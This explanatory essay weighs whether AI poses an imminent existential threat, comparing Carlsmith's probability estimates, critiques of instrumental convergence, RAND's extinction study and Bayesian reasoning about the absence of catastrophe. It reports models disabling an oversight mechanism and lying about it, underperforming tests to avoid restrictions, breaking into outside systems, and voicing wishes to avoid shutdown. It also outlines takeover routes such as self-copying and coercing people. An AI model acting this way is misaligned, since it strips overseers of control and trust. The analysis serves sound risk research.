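# Evidence of an Imminent Existential Threat from AI, and How to Weigh Its Absence Against Latent Capability

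## What the question asks and what its terms mean

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning less than a decade later, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Nobody has shown that any AI system is about to cause such a catastrophe. Some researchers still argue that much of what one would require already exists, and that its absence so far is little reassurance. Their critics think that a danger nobody can demonstrate is a poor basis for policy.

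This argument reached the general public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend), publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Critics answered that no one had shown how this would happen. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticized Coxon's post as vague and lacking proof. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, supposed that machines had both superintelligence (abilities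 far beyond those of the best humans) and a wish to take over, but wrote that even then, none of those who warn of extinction had ever explained with any sophistication how the two would lead to everyone's death.

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system, and its weights are the numbers that training sets. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a terminal, with little or no human oversight. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. A model has open weights when its developer publishes its weights, so that anyone can download, alter and run it, and the developer cannot take it back.

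### Which systems

People use the sentence "AI could kill us all" for at least three claims:

- AI systems that exist today could cause an existential catastrophe.
- Systems that developers expect to build within a few years could cause one.
- Some future system, at no particular date, could cause one.

Evidence for the claim about some future system barely supports the claim about today's systems, and refuting the claim about today's systems does not refute the other two. In much of the September quarrel, one side defended one claim while the other side attacked a different one.

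Hardly anyone defends the claim about present systems. The Oxford philosopher Bales (2025) writes that most people doubt that AI can currently cause a catastrophe on this scale, though the likelihood grows as the technology becomes more capable and more widespread. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. They found early signs of the abilities that a loss of control would require, but not at the necessary level. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Coxon's warning was also about the future. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes him as saying, "These will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything". Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote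 in a post that appears in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose control of it.

Marcus, on the other side, says that superintelligent machines do not exist yet but presumably will eventually. The two camps are therefore closer than the headlines suggested, since they mostly agree about the present and agree that far more capable systems are coming. They disagree about how soon those systems will arrive, whether they would turn against people, and what a superintelligence could do to eight billion people.

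A verdict on "present systems" also goes out of date quickly. When Bengio and colleagues judged in February that agents could not yet operate on their own for long, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They also note that the length of task an agent can manage alone had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, so their judgement should be cited with its date.

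### How bad

An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. Bales takes two further examples from the philosopher Toby Ord: a collapse of civilisation from which there is no recovery, and a permanent dystopian dictatorship. Like extinction, both are permanent. A disease designed with the help of AI that killed a hundred million people would be among the worst events in history, but it would be a catastrophic harm rather than an existential catastrophe, because humanity could still recover from it.

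Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, draw a similar line for loss of control. They rate twelve scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people the harm affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it would be to interrupt), and from these they derive three grades. A "deviation" causes some harm but falls short of the threshold that the US government uses for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They exclude the gradual disempowerment of humanity as too uncertain, so their strict grade is narrower than existential catastrophe.

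Public discussion rarely distinguishes between these. "Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what the bracketed phrase, which came from an Anthropic researcher, is supposed to cover. The usual answer is permanent disempowerment, which matters for Marcus's objection. He is right that few writers explain how a system could kill every human, including people on remote islands and in bunkers. But a system could permanently disempower humanity just by taking the decisive positions and keeping them. That would still be very difficult, but an argument that AI could not kill everyone does not show that it could not do this.

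### How soon

The word "imminent" is useful only with a stated timeframe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned on 12 September 2026 that, without more work on safeguards, AI agents acting as a swarm could be capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months, according to ABC News. People could conceivably undo that harm. Coxon's "end of the decade" was then between three and just over four years away, depending on when the decade is taken to end, and Hubinger spoke of ten years.

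If "imminent" means within three years, a 10% chance of extinction within ten years may or may not describe an imminent threat, depending on how the risk is spread over the decade. If the risk is the same every year, the chance is about 3% within three years and about 0.5% within six months. But people who give such estimates generally expect the risk to rise as systems become more powerful. If the yearly risk doubles each year and still adds up to 10% over the decade, the chance within three years is less than 0.1%. If instead superintelligence arrives in the third year and the danger is greatest on its arrival, most of the 10% could fall within the first three years. Judging whether the threat is imminent therefore requires a forecast of when particular systems will appear.

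How soon a threat is expected also affects policy. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied to a statement in which industry leaders and others had called avoiding extinction from AI a global priority. It argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and asked whether the signatories thought the threat was as pressing as an ongoing pandemic or the war in Ukraine. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) sorts opinion into camps partly by how soon people expect serious risks. The camp that expects superintelligence in the near future, and with it sophisticated cyberattacks beyond human control, might want a revolutionary approach to regulation.

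### What would count as evidence

Direct evidence would exist if someone caught an AI system, or people using one, trying to cause a catastrophe. It would also exist if a system demonstrated, under realistic conditions, all the abilities needed to succeed. Neither has happened in public. All other evidence is indirect and consists of trends in what models can do, demonstrations of single abilities that a catastrophe would require, and arguments about how capable systems would behave.

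Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, sorted the evidence then available into empirical findings, conceptual arguments and expert opinion. The empirical evidence was strong for specification gaming, in which a system meets its goal as literally stated but not as intended. There was no public example of an AI system seeking power against its developers' wishes, and Hadshar concluded that nobody could be extremely confident in either direction. Evidence of individual abilities has since grown. Bengio and colleagues describe a model that, when researchers told it to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into the real computer systems of other organisations. None of these cases was an attempt to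 cause a catastrophe, and in the July cases people had switched off some of the guardrails.

The September critics asked for different kinds of proof. Forlini wanted screenshots, emails and cases in which executives had ignored warning signs. That evidence would show how two companies behave, but little about whether a superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Marcus wanted a mechanism, which someone could provide without leaking internal documents.

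### Three senses of latent capability

A latent capability is an existing ability to cause harm that nobody has yet shown or used. It can be latent in three ways, and each requires a different kind of search.

A model that people have already tested may still have the ability if the tests failed to draw it out. Evaluators call the effort to get a model's best performance "elicitation", and weak elicitation gives a falsely low result. The model's own behaviour can also make the result falsely low. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues review, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when told that a high score would lead to restrictions on their deployment.

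The ability may also exist in a model that has not been released. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. It said that one of the models was "even more capable" than its newest release and still in internal testing. Outsiders who had examined only OpenAI's released products could not have measured that model's abilities.

The remaining possibility is that no single model has the ability, but someone could get it by combining existing models, tools and access. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI in a cyberattack on about 30 companies and government agencies. The model was already in ordinary commercial use, and the attackers supplied the intent and assembled the system around it. Open weights make this possible for more people, because anyone with enough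 computing power can remove a model's safeguards and connect it to any tools they choose.

All three examples are of abilities that were eventually discovered, as any example must be. This makes the concept easy to abuse, because someone determined to believe in a hidden ability can treat every test that finds nothing as a sign of how well hidden it is. A claim of latent capability is worth taking seriously when there is a way to check it, such as a better test, access to the unreleased model, or an attempt to assemble the parts under controlled conditions. A claim that someone might invent a capability one day is a forecast about something that does not yet exist.

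### Means, motive and opportunity

Bengio and colleagues name three factors that would have to combine for a loss of control. The AI system must have sufficient capabilities, it must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it, or lets it gain, the access to do damage. For the last factor, they consider how critical the surrounding systems are (a power grid or a bank, for example), what channels the AI has to the outside world, and what it has permission to do.

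"Motive" here means a tendency in behaviour and doesn't imply feelings or consciousness. Training can produce a wrong motive by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The motive can also come from a person who instructs a system to do harm. That is why accounts of AI catastrophe usually describe two routes, people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it.

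An AI system with the means and opportunity to cause harm is a hazard even if it has no motive. Stix and colleagues say society is in a "state of vulnerability" when AI systems have, or could obtain, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control, and only a catalyst is missing. That catalyst could be misalignment or a malfunction in a system whose aims are fine. They think society has not yet reached this state, but expect that it eventually will unless it more carefully manages the commercial and strategic pressures to deploy AI. Once society is in this state, they argue, a threat is highly likely to emerge eventually.

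They give no probabilities, but a numerical example illustrates the reasoning. If a trigger has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, the chance of at least one is about 10% over ten years and about 40% over fifty. A first year without a trigger would be the expected result and would hardly change these estimates. The argument depends on the yearly chance staying constant. If safeguards improve fast enough, the chance can shrink every year and the total can stay small indefinitely.

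Benthall uses a standard formula that defines risk as the probability of a hazard, times the value of what is exposed to it, times the vulnerability of what is exposed. Since the first term is a probability, an event that has never occurred can still carry a risk. But Benthall cites the formula critically, arguing that when the exposure is all future human lives, almost any probability yields an enormous product. The assessment therefore depends on specifying the hazard, and "AI" is much too vague to do that.

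### The main positions

Behind the quarrel over terms lies a practical problem that Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The precautionary principle, a family of rules on which lack of proof is no sufficient reason to forgo protection, is one well-known response. People also mix their answers. Marcus rejects the extinction scenario and worries about the harm AI does now. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) grants that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks and would still deal with more urgent harms first. Four positions account for most of the debate:

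- The threat is near: Coxon and Hubinger think that AI could kill everyone within about a decade, and Hubinger adds that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.
- The threat is not shown but the ingredients exist: no one has demonstrated a system that could cause an existential catastrophe, yet enough of the necessary abilities, tendencies and access is already in place that someone could combine them with little warning.
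- The evidence is too weak to guide policy: the unknowns multiply so fast as forecasts reach further ahead that planning around them is impractical, which is the argument of Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*.
- The talk distracts from present harms: AI is already doing damage in fields such as war and health care, according to Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), and the extinction story is one that the industry itself has imposed on the public, according to Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*.

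## The argument that the ingredients for catastrophe already exist

People who think that the ingredients for very serious harm are already in place usually make some version of this argument:

1. AI systems have the component abilities that such harm would require, or soon will.
2. They have enough access to computers, money and infrastructure to use those abilities on a large scale.
3. Nobody has safeguards that would reliably stop a capable system, or a person using one, from doing great damage.
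4. Therefore serious harm needs only a trigger, such as a malicious user, an accident or a misaligned system.

The premises about abilities and access are empirical. Researchers can test whether a model finds flaws in software, and a company can list the systems its agents can reach. But the answers go out of date quickly. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025), finished in February 2025, described language models' ability to carry out cyberattacks as rudimentary. Seventeen months later, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their models.

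The premise about safeguards is partly conceptual. Today's safeguards are known to fail sometimes, but no one can observe whether a safeguard would hold against a system far more capable than the people overseeing it, because no such system exists yet. The step to the conclusion is also conceptual, since it assumes that someone could combine the separate abilities and that a trigger will come before the safeguards improve.

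Getting from serious harm to existential catastrophe also takes further premises. Someone could accept the whole argument, expect terrible cyberattacks, and still think it very unlikely that humanity will permanently lose control of its future.

### Carlsmith's calculation

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out those further premises and estimated the probability of each. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would involve, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. He excluded catastrophes in which people use AI as a weapon. Each probability in the table below assumes that everything above it has happened.

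| What has to be true by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
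| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% estimates, for alignment difficulty and disempowerment, matter most. Carlsmith expected alignment to be difficult because developers select systems for their behavior without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. But he also thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems before release. He pointed out that $1 trillion in damage is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than the permanent disempowerment of all humanity.

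AI has improved a great deal since 2021. If powerful agents are now certain to become feasible and Carlsmith's other figures stay the same, the product rises only from about 5% to about 8%. If the incentives are certain as well, it reaches just under 10%. Someone who is convinced that the abilities are coming, and who accepts the other figures, should therefore still think such a catastrophe unlikely by 2070. Doubling both of the 40% figures has a much larger effect, raising the product to about 32% if feasibility is certain.

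This substitution is a little too simple, because when powerful systems arrive also affects the other premises. One of Carlsmith's reasons for hope about alignment was that fifty years is a long time to make progress. If the systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will not have had that time, and the 40% for alignment being much harder should probably go up.

Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. His note gives no new figures for the separate premises, but even certainty about feasibility would not have raised the product above 10%, so he had presumably also become more pessimistic about at least one other premise. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that AI would destroy humanity's entire future. That figure has no 2070 deadline, so it is not an update of the original 5%.

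The same post supports the premise about safeguards, at least for superintelligence. Carlsmith, who was about to start work on the character of Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The most promising plan he knew of was to get lucky, or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem quickly, in a field where people cannot learn by trial and error from the failures that matter most. He planned to accept shares in the company, so this was an inconvenient belief for him. The post is much weaker evidence about whether present models have good enough safeguards for their own capabilities.

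Carlsmith himself cautions against giving these numbers much weight. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who were already worried about it. He also noted that the number of steps can bias the answer, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, and every extra step then lowers the product. A version with three premises also gave about 5%, but this was a weak check because he had deliberately kept his figures consistent. Catastrophe could also happen in ways that do not fit his six premises, and he would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking of that kind.

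The calculation is most useful for showing where people disagree. Two people who both expect very powerful AI can differ tenfold in their final estimates because they disagree about alignment and about whether people could contain a system that went wrong.

### Whether AI systems would seek power

In 2023 there was no public case of a misaligned system seeking power. The strong evidence in Hadshar's review was for specification gaming. In one of its examples, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent never finished the race but went in circles, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, because that earned the most points. In another example, a health-care system predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients have worse access to care, so less money is spent on them, and the system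 rated them as healthier than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

The health-care example shows that the problem also occurs outside games, though the harm was of an ordinary kind that people found and could correct. Hadshar thought it unclear whether specification gaming would ever become extreme enough to threaten humanity. She found the evidence even weaker for goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but departs from it afterwards. Two experiments suggested that the problem might grow with capability. In one, larger language models more often expressed a desire for power and for avoiding shutdown. In the other, more capable agents with a badly specified goal strayed further from what their designers wanted, sometimes very suddenly. The second result is more troubling, because many things could lead a model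 trained on human writing to produce a sentence about wanting power.

Hadshar also interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI, but no sceptics. Several said that empirical evidence was only a small part of why they were concerned. So in 2023, the case for expecting power-seeking rested mostly on arguments about how capable agents would behave. Later incidents, such as the break-ins of July 2026, are relevant to the gap in empirical evidence that Hadshar found.

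The central idea in that argument is instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and not being switched off would help an agent to achieve almost any goal, so agents with very different goals might all pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this runs together three claims:

- Power would help agents to achieve many different goals.
- Many agents will therefore pursue power.
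- Many agents will pursue so much power that, if they succeed, they permanently disempower humanity.

Carlsmith's argument requires the claim about disempowerment, but many of the usual defences support only the claim that power is useful. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. A misaligned system is also not necessarily dangerous, since one that valued green tea slightly too highly would count as misaligned. To threaten humanity, a system would have to have very little aversion to disempowering people, or want something else enough to outweigh that aversion.

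Thorstad doubts that training will produce systems like that. Many of the known failures involve very simple agents, such as one that learned to collect keys when its task was to open chests. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

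Thorstad's logical point is good, and people should stop citing instrumental convergence as if it proved that AI will take over. The conversation with GPT-4o proves much less. It shows that the model knew the right answer, but nobody worried about superintelligence thinks it would be ignorant of what people want. Carlsmith had already warned that a system can pass every test and clearly know how its developers want it to behave, and that this may still tell us little about how it will behave in use. The model that disabled a simulated oversight mechanism after researchers told it to succeed "at all costs" is a small example of a system acting against an obvious human interest, though this is very far from disempowering humanity. Thorstad has shown that nobody has established the premise, but Carlsmith can accept this, since he gives the premise a probability well short of certainty.

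### Whether the argument needs rapid self-improvement

Many of the best-known warnings include an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI, the improved systems do so faster, and abilities soon far exceed the human level. Thorstad also criticizes this idea. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2024 work of his among those arguing that the case for an explosion often rests on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth. Other critics it cites expect diminishing returns, or physical limits on how far a system can improve itself.

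El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, objected that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement without human direction in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea. Experiments had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and human researchers had made every major design advance of 2023 to 2025. El Louadi added that spending on research had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while the annual gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6.

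That last comparison is weak because MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top, however fast they are improving at other things. The paper also dates from November 2025, before the faster progress of 2026, so it cannot show whether a feedback loop has started since then.

Even if El Louadi and Thorstad are right, much of the argument still holds. None of Carlsmith's six premises involves an intelligence explosion, and he thinks serious risk can arise without one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest in *AI Survival Stories* that large numbers of AI systems could substitute for superintelligence. Millions of systems with roughly human abilities, in charge of much of the economy and many weapons, might come into conflict with people and win.

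Slow improvement would give people more time to see smaller failures, withdraw products and pass laws. Carlsmith agrees that this would help, but gives several reasons why it might not be enough. A company can train away the behaviour people notice without changing the system's objectives, and a more capable system is better at working out what people will notice. The objection to rapid self-improvement therefore counts more against an imminent catastrophe than against an eventual one.

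### From great damage to extinction

Marcus complains that nobody explains how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, and two colleagues tried to work this out in a 2025 study, and Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try.

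They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. They judged that even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive and could rebuild. They considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and an attacker would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, although a vast and deliberate effort to heat the planet might.

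In all of these scenarios, the AI system would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after human society began to collapse. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about and could not happen by accident, but is not impossible. He thinks someone could plausibly build a system that met all four conditions, perhaps without intending to.

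This partly answers Marcus, but it supports his argument about as much as it weakens it. Someone has now examined the last step in detail and found it much harder than the slogans suggest. That work also shows that the list of existing ingredients is incomplete for extinction. In Noema, the neuroscientist Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that AI depends on people to mine its materials, make its chips, run its power plants and lay its cables. A superintelligence that killed everyone would lose all of this unless machines had first taken over the entire supply chain. Richards and colleagues expect that to take a long time, and each major step would give people a chance to intervene.

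The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies and publicises existential risks, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It mainly argues that conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI system could similarly gain control by killing very few people, or none, and would then have as long as it liked to do anything else. The Observatory also asks why a superintelligence should restrict itself to the three methods that RAND studied.

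The reply is right that loss of control could come before extinction and would be easier to bring about. But the Dutch example is less helpful than it looks, because an invading army was already in the country when the bombs fell. The number of deaths leaves out what made the threat credible, and an AI system would need some equivalent of that army. The occupation also ended after five years, and the country recovered. To make its control permanent, an AI system would have to hold power against resistance from people and perhaps from other AI systems.

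Carlsmith describes ways an AI system might try to gain power. It could steal or earn money, break into computers and run more copies of itself on them, and pay, persuade or threaten people into doing physical work. This weakens the argument that AI is not a threat while it depends on people, because a system that needs people can employ them. A system with long-term aims might also behave well for years, until machines had replaced the workers it depended on. Even so, Carlsmith presents these as possibilities that face serious obstacles. Someone might detect the theft, factories are hard to hide, and people would also be using AI for defence.

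### Catastrophe without a decisive event

All of this assumes a contest that AI wins. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis and also describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions. These are familiar ones, such as manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, discrimination, surveillance and job losses, and they gradually weaken institutions, markets and trust between people. Eventually society becomes so fragile that a moderate shock it would once have absorbed leads to a collapse from which it cannot recover.

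Bales develops a similar idea, which he calls a polycrisis. He breaks it into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will make one another much worse, and the result will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. To distinguish it from the usual takeover story, he assumes that power stays divided among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for humans to follow, and that no AI agent has an insatiable goal.

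The harms might make one another worse. If disinformation has destroyed trust in the government, people may ignore its instructions after a cyberattack on the power grid. If automation has also put many of them out of work, the government may have less tax revenue to repair the damage. None of this requires anyone to want to destroy civilisation or any AI system to seek power, so Thorstad's objection does not apply to the gradual route. RAND's four requirements do not apply either, because they concern a deliberate attempt at extinction.

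But the gradual route has its own difficulty, which is explaining why the damage would be permanent. Bales mentions the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The health service recovered, as societies have from depressions, epidemics and wars much worse than any harm AI has yet done. Anyone who argues that AI's harms would lead to existential catastrophe has to show why they would compound faster than people could repair them, and why nobody could rebuild afterwards.

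Bales does not claim to have shown that this is likely. He compares his work to NASA's studies of how a space mission might fail, where a failure can deserve attention without being inevitable. He also concentrates on what might go wrong and deliberately sets aside benefits such as better cyberdefence. Kasirzadeh leaves open how to judge where the critical thresholds lie, and without a way to do that, nobody can tell whether society is close to one or far away. The gradual route therefore gives a reason to take present harms more seriously, but it cannot support a claim that existential catastrophe will happen within three years or ten.

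### Disasters that have their ingredients and never come

Almost every kitchen contains what a house fire requires, but very few houses burn down. Similarly, states have had the means to fight a devastating nuclear war for decades without fighting one. Knowing that a disaster needs only a trigger is therefore not enough to predict it, since people would otherwise have been right to expect dozens of disasters that have not happened.

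A strong objection to the bare argument is that a trigger can be rare, and people can put barriers between it and the harm. Although Carlsmith is worried, he lists cases in which people held back from a technology. Accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, perhaps too much. Fewer states have acquired nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950. People have largely refrained from cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons. He thinks frightening AI failures could lead to similar restraint, including worldwide bans on some systems.

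But these examples do not show that restraint happens by itself. Carlsmith gives climate change as a counterexample. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and a consensus began to form in the 1980s. Emissions have remained a problem because many actors profit from them and none can solve the problem alone. AI companies are in a similar position when each fears that a less careful rival will overtake it.

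Unlike a kitchen fire or a leaking reactor, a capable misaligned agent might also look for gaps in the barriers around it. A safety record from passive hazards could therefore make people overconfident. This reply has force only if the system has aims of its own, which is the premise that Thorstad disputes.

The comparison with other dangers shows that the ingredients argument is a reason to look more closely. The argument identifies where harm could occur, but not how often triggers arise or how well the barriers work.

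### What a sceptic has to believe

So far the burden has been on those who fear a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues reverse it by asking how humanity would survive. They count extinction, a drastic and very long-lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as ways of not surviving. They then describe four "survival stories":

- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too difficult, and AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. The trouble with this story is that AI has improved rapidly, with enormous amounts of money and talent behind it.
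- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful. Everyone would have to keep to the ban, although each country and company would gain by breaking it.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. Cappelen and colleagues expect conflict even so, over scarce resources and over human attempts to control AI.
- **Oversight:** some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them. The more powerful the systems become, the more reliable the detection has to be, and there are limits to how reliable people can make it.

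Only one of the stories has to come true for humanity to survive. Cappelen and colleagues compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, where a danger gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. The chance of destruction is the chance that technical progress does not plateau, times the chance that a ban then fails, and so on through alignment and oversight.

Someone who gives each story an even chance, if the earlier ones fail, ends up with a 6% chance of destruction. To get below 1%, a sceptic has to give each story a chance of about 68%, and to get down to one in a million, about 97%. Cappelen and colleagues argue that nobody can rule out significant risk without being unreasonably confident in these stories. That seems right about a sceptic who puts the risk near zero, but putting it at 1% takes a fair amount of optimism at each stage, which is not obviously unreasonable.

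Shifting the burden of proof adds no evidence. Carlsmith multiplies the chances that things go wrong at each stage, and Cappelen and colleagues do much the same with a different list of stages. A consistent person considering the same outcome over the same period should get the same answer from both. The survival stories are useful because they make sceptics state their reasons. Calling the scenario speculative is not in itself a reason to expect survival, because a permanent worldwide ban and perfectly reliable oversight are speculative too.

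Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, though they think their challenges could apply to shorter periods too. They discuss the view that language models will never lead to human-level AI without a fundamentally new design, and answer that such obstacles may affect the next few decades more than the next few millennia. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks AI will never be dangerous. But someone who doubts only that a catastrophe will come within three years is right if the necessary systems arrive late, or if barriers such as a technical plateau or a ban hold for those three years.

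## What the lack of a catastrophe so far can and cannot show

In the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, people have put AI systems to a very wide range of uses, and no existential catastrophe has occurred. Sceptics find this reassuring. The common reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is wrong as it stands, but people who fear the danger can make a good part of their case without it.

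Cook (2011) objects that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" confuses evidence with proof. Nobody has seen a dodo for three centuries, which is overwhelming evidence, though not proof, that the bird is extinct. Such evidence can mislead. Scientists knew the coelacanth only from fossils and thought it had died out 65 million years ago, until a fisherman caught one in 1938.

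Detection power is the chance that a search, or a period of waiting, would reveal something if it were real. The dodo would have been much easier to find than the coelacanth, because it was a large flightless bird on one island, whereas coelacanths live in deep water where few people fish. Detection power is close to zero if nobody looks. *Zvi's Law of No Evidence* makes this point about Bigfoot. "No evidence" can mean that explorers searched and found nothing, or that nobody searched, and only a failed search is evidence against Bigfoot's existence.

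### How silence changes a belief

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a belief after an observation. If H is a hypothesis and E is an observation, then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

Here P(H) is the probability someone gives the hypothesis beforehand, and P(H | E) is the probability they should give it after observing E. The rule is easier to use with odds. Dividing the equation for H by the same equation for "not H" removes P(E) and leaves

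odds afterwards = odds beforehand × [P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not H)]

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It compares the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true with its probability if the hypothesis is false. The philosopher Elliott Sober uses this ratio to measure the strength of evidence, but notes that other measures would need other definitions.

Let d, the detection power, be the probability that current AI systems would have caused a catastrophe by now if they were dangerous. The probability of seeing no catastrophe is then 1 − d if they are dangerous and 1 if they are not. The likelihood ratio for danger over no danger is therefore 1 − d, so the absence of a catastrophe is no evidence against danger if d is 0, and stronger evidence the closer d is to 1.

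Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief that current systems are dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the danger had a 20% chance of becoming apparent by now, the fact that it hasn't multiplies those odds by 0.8, and the belief falls to about 8.2%. If it had a 90% chance, the odds are multiplied by 0.1, and the belief falls to about 1.1%. Two people who agree about the record and the starting probability can therefore end up more than sevenfold apart because they disagree about how likely the danger was to become apparent by now.

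The value of d also depends on which systems the hypothesis covers. Systems that developers will build in 2029 cannot have harmed anyone yet, so the lack of a catastrophe so far barely affects the claim that they will be dangerous. It is strongest as evidence against the claim that present systems are dangerous.

If a danger would make visible incidents more likely, the absence of incidents cannot be evidence for that danger. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives an example of this mistake. In February 1942, Earl Warren, then a senior official in California, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese-Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". Yudkowsky objects, in a passage that Econlib quotes, that the probability someone assigns to a claim before an observation must equal the average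 of the probabilities they would assign after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If sabotage would have raised the probability of a secret network, its absence had to lower that probability, if only slightly.

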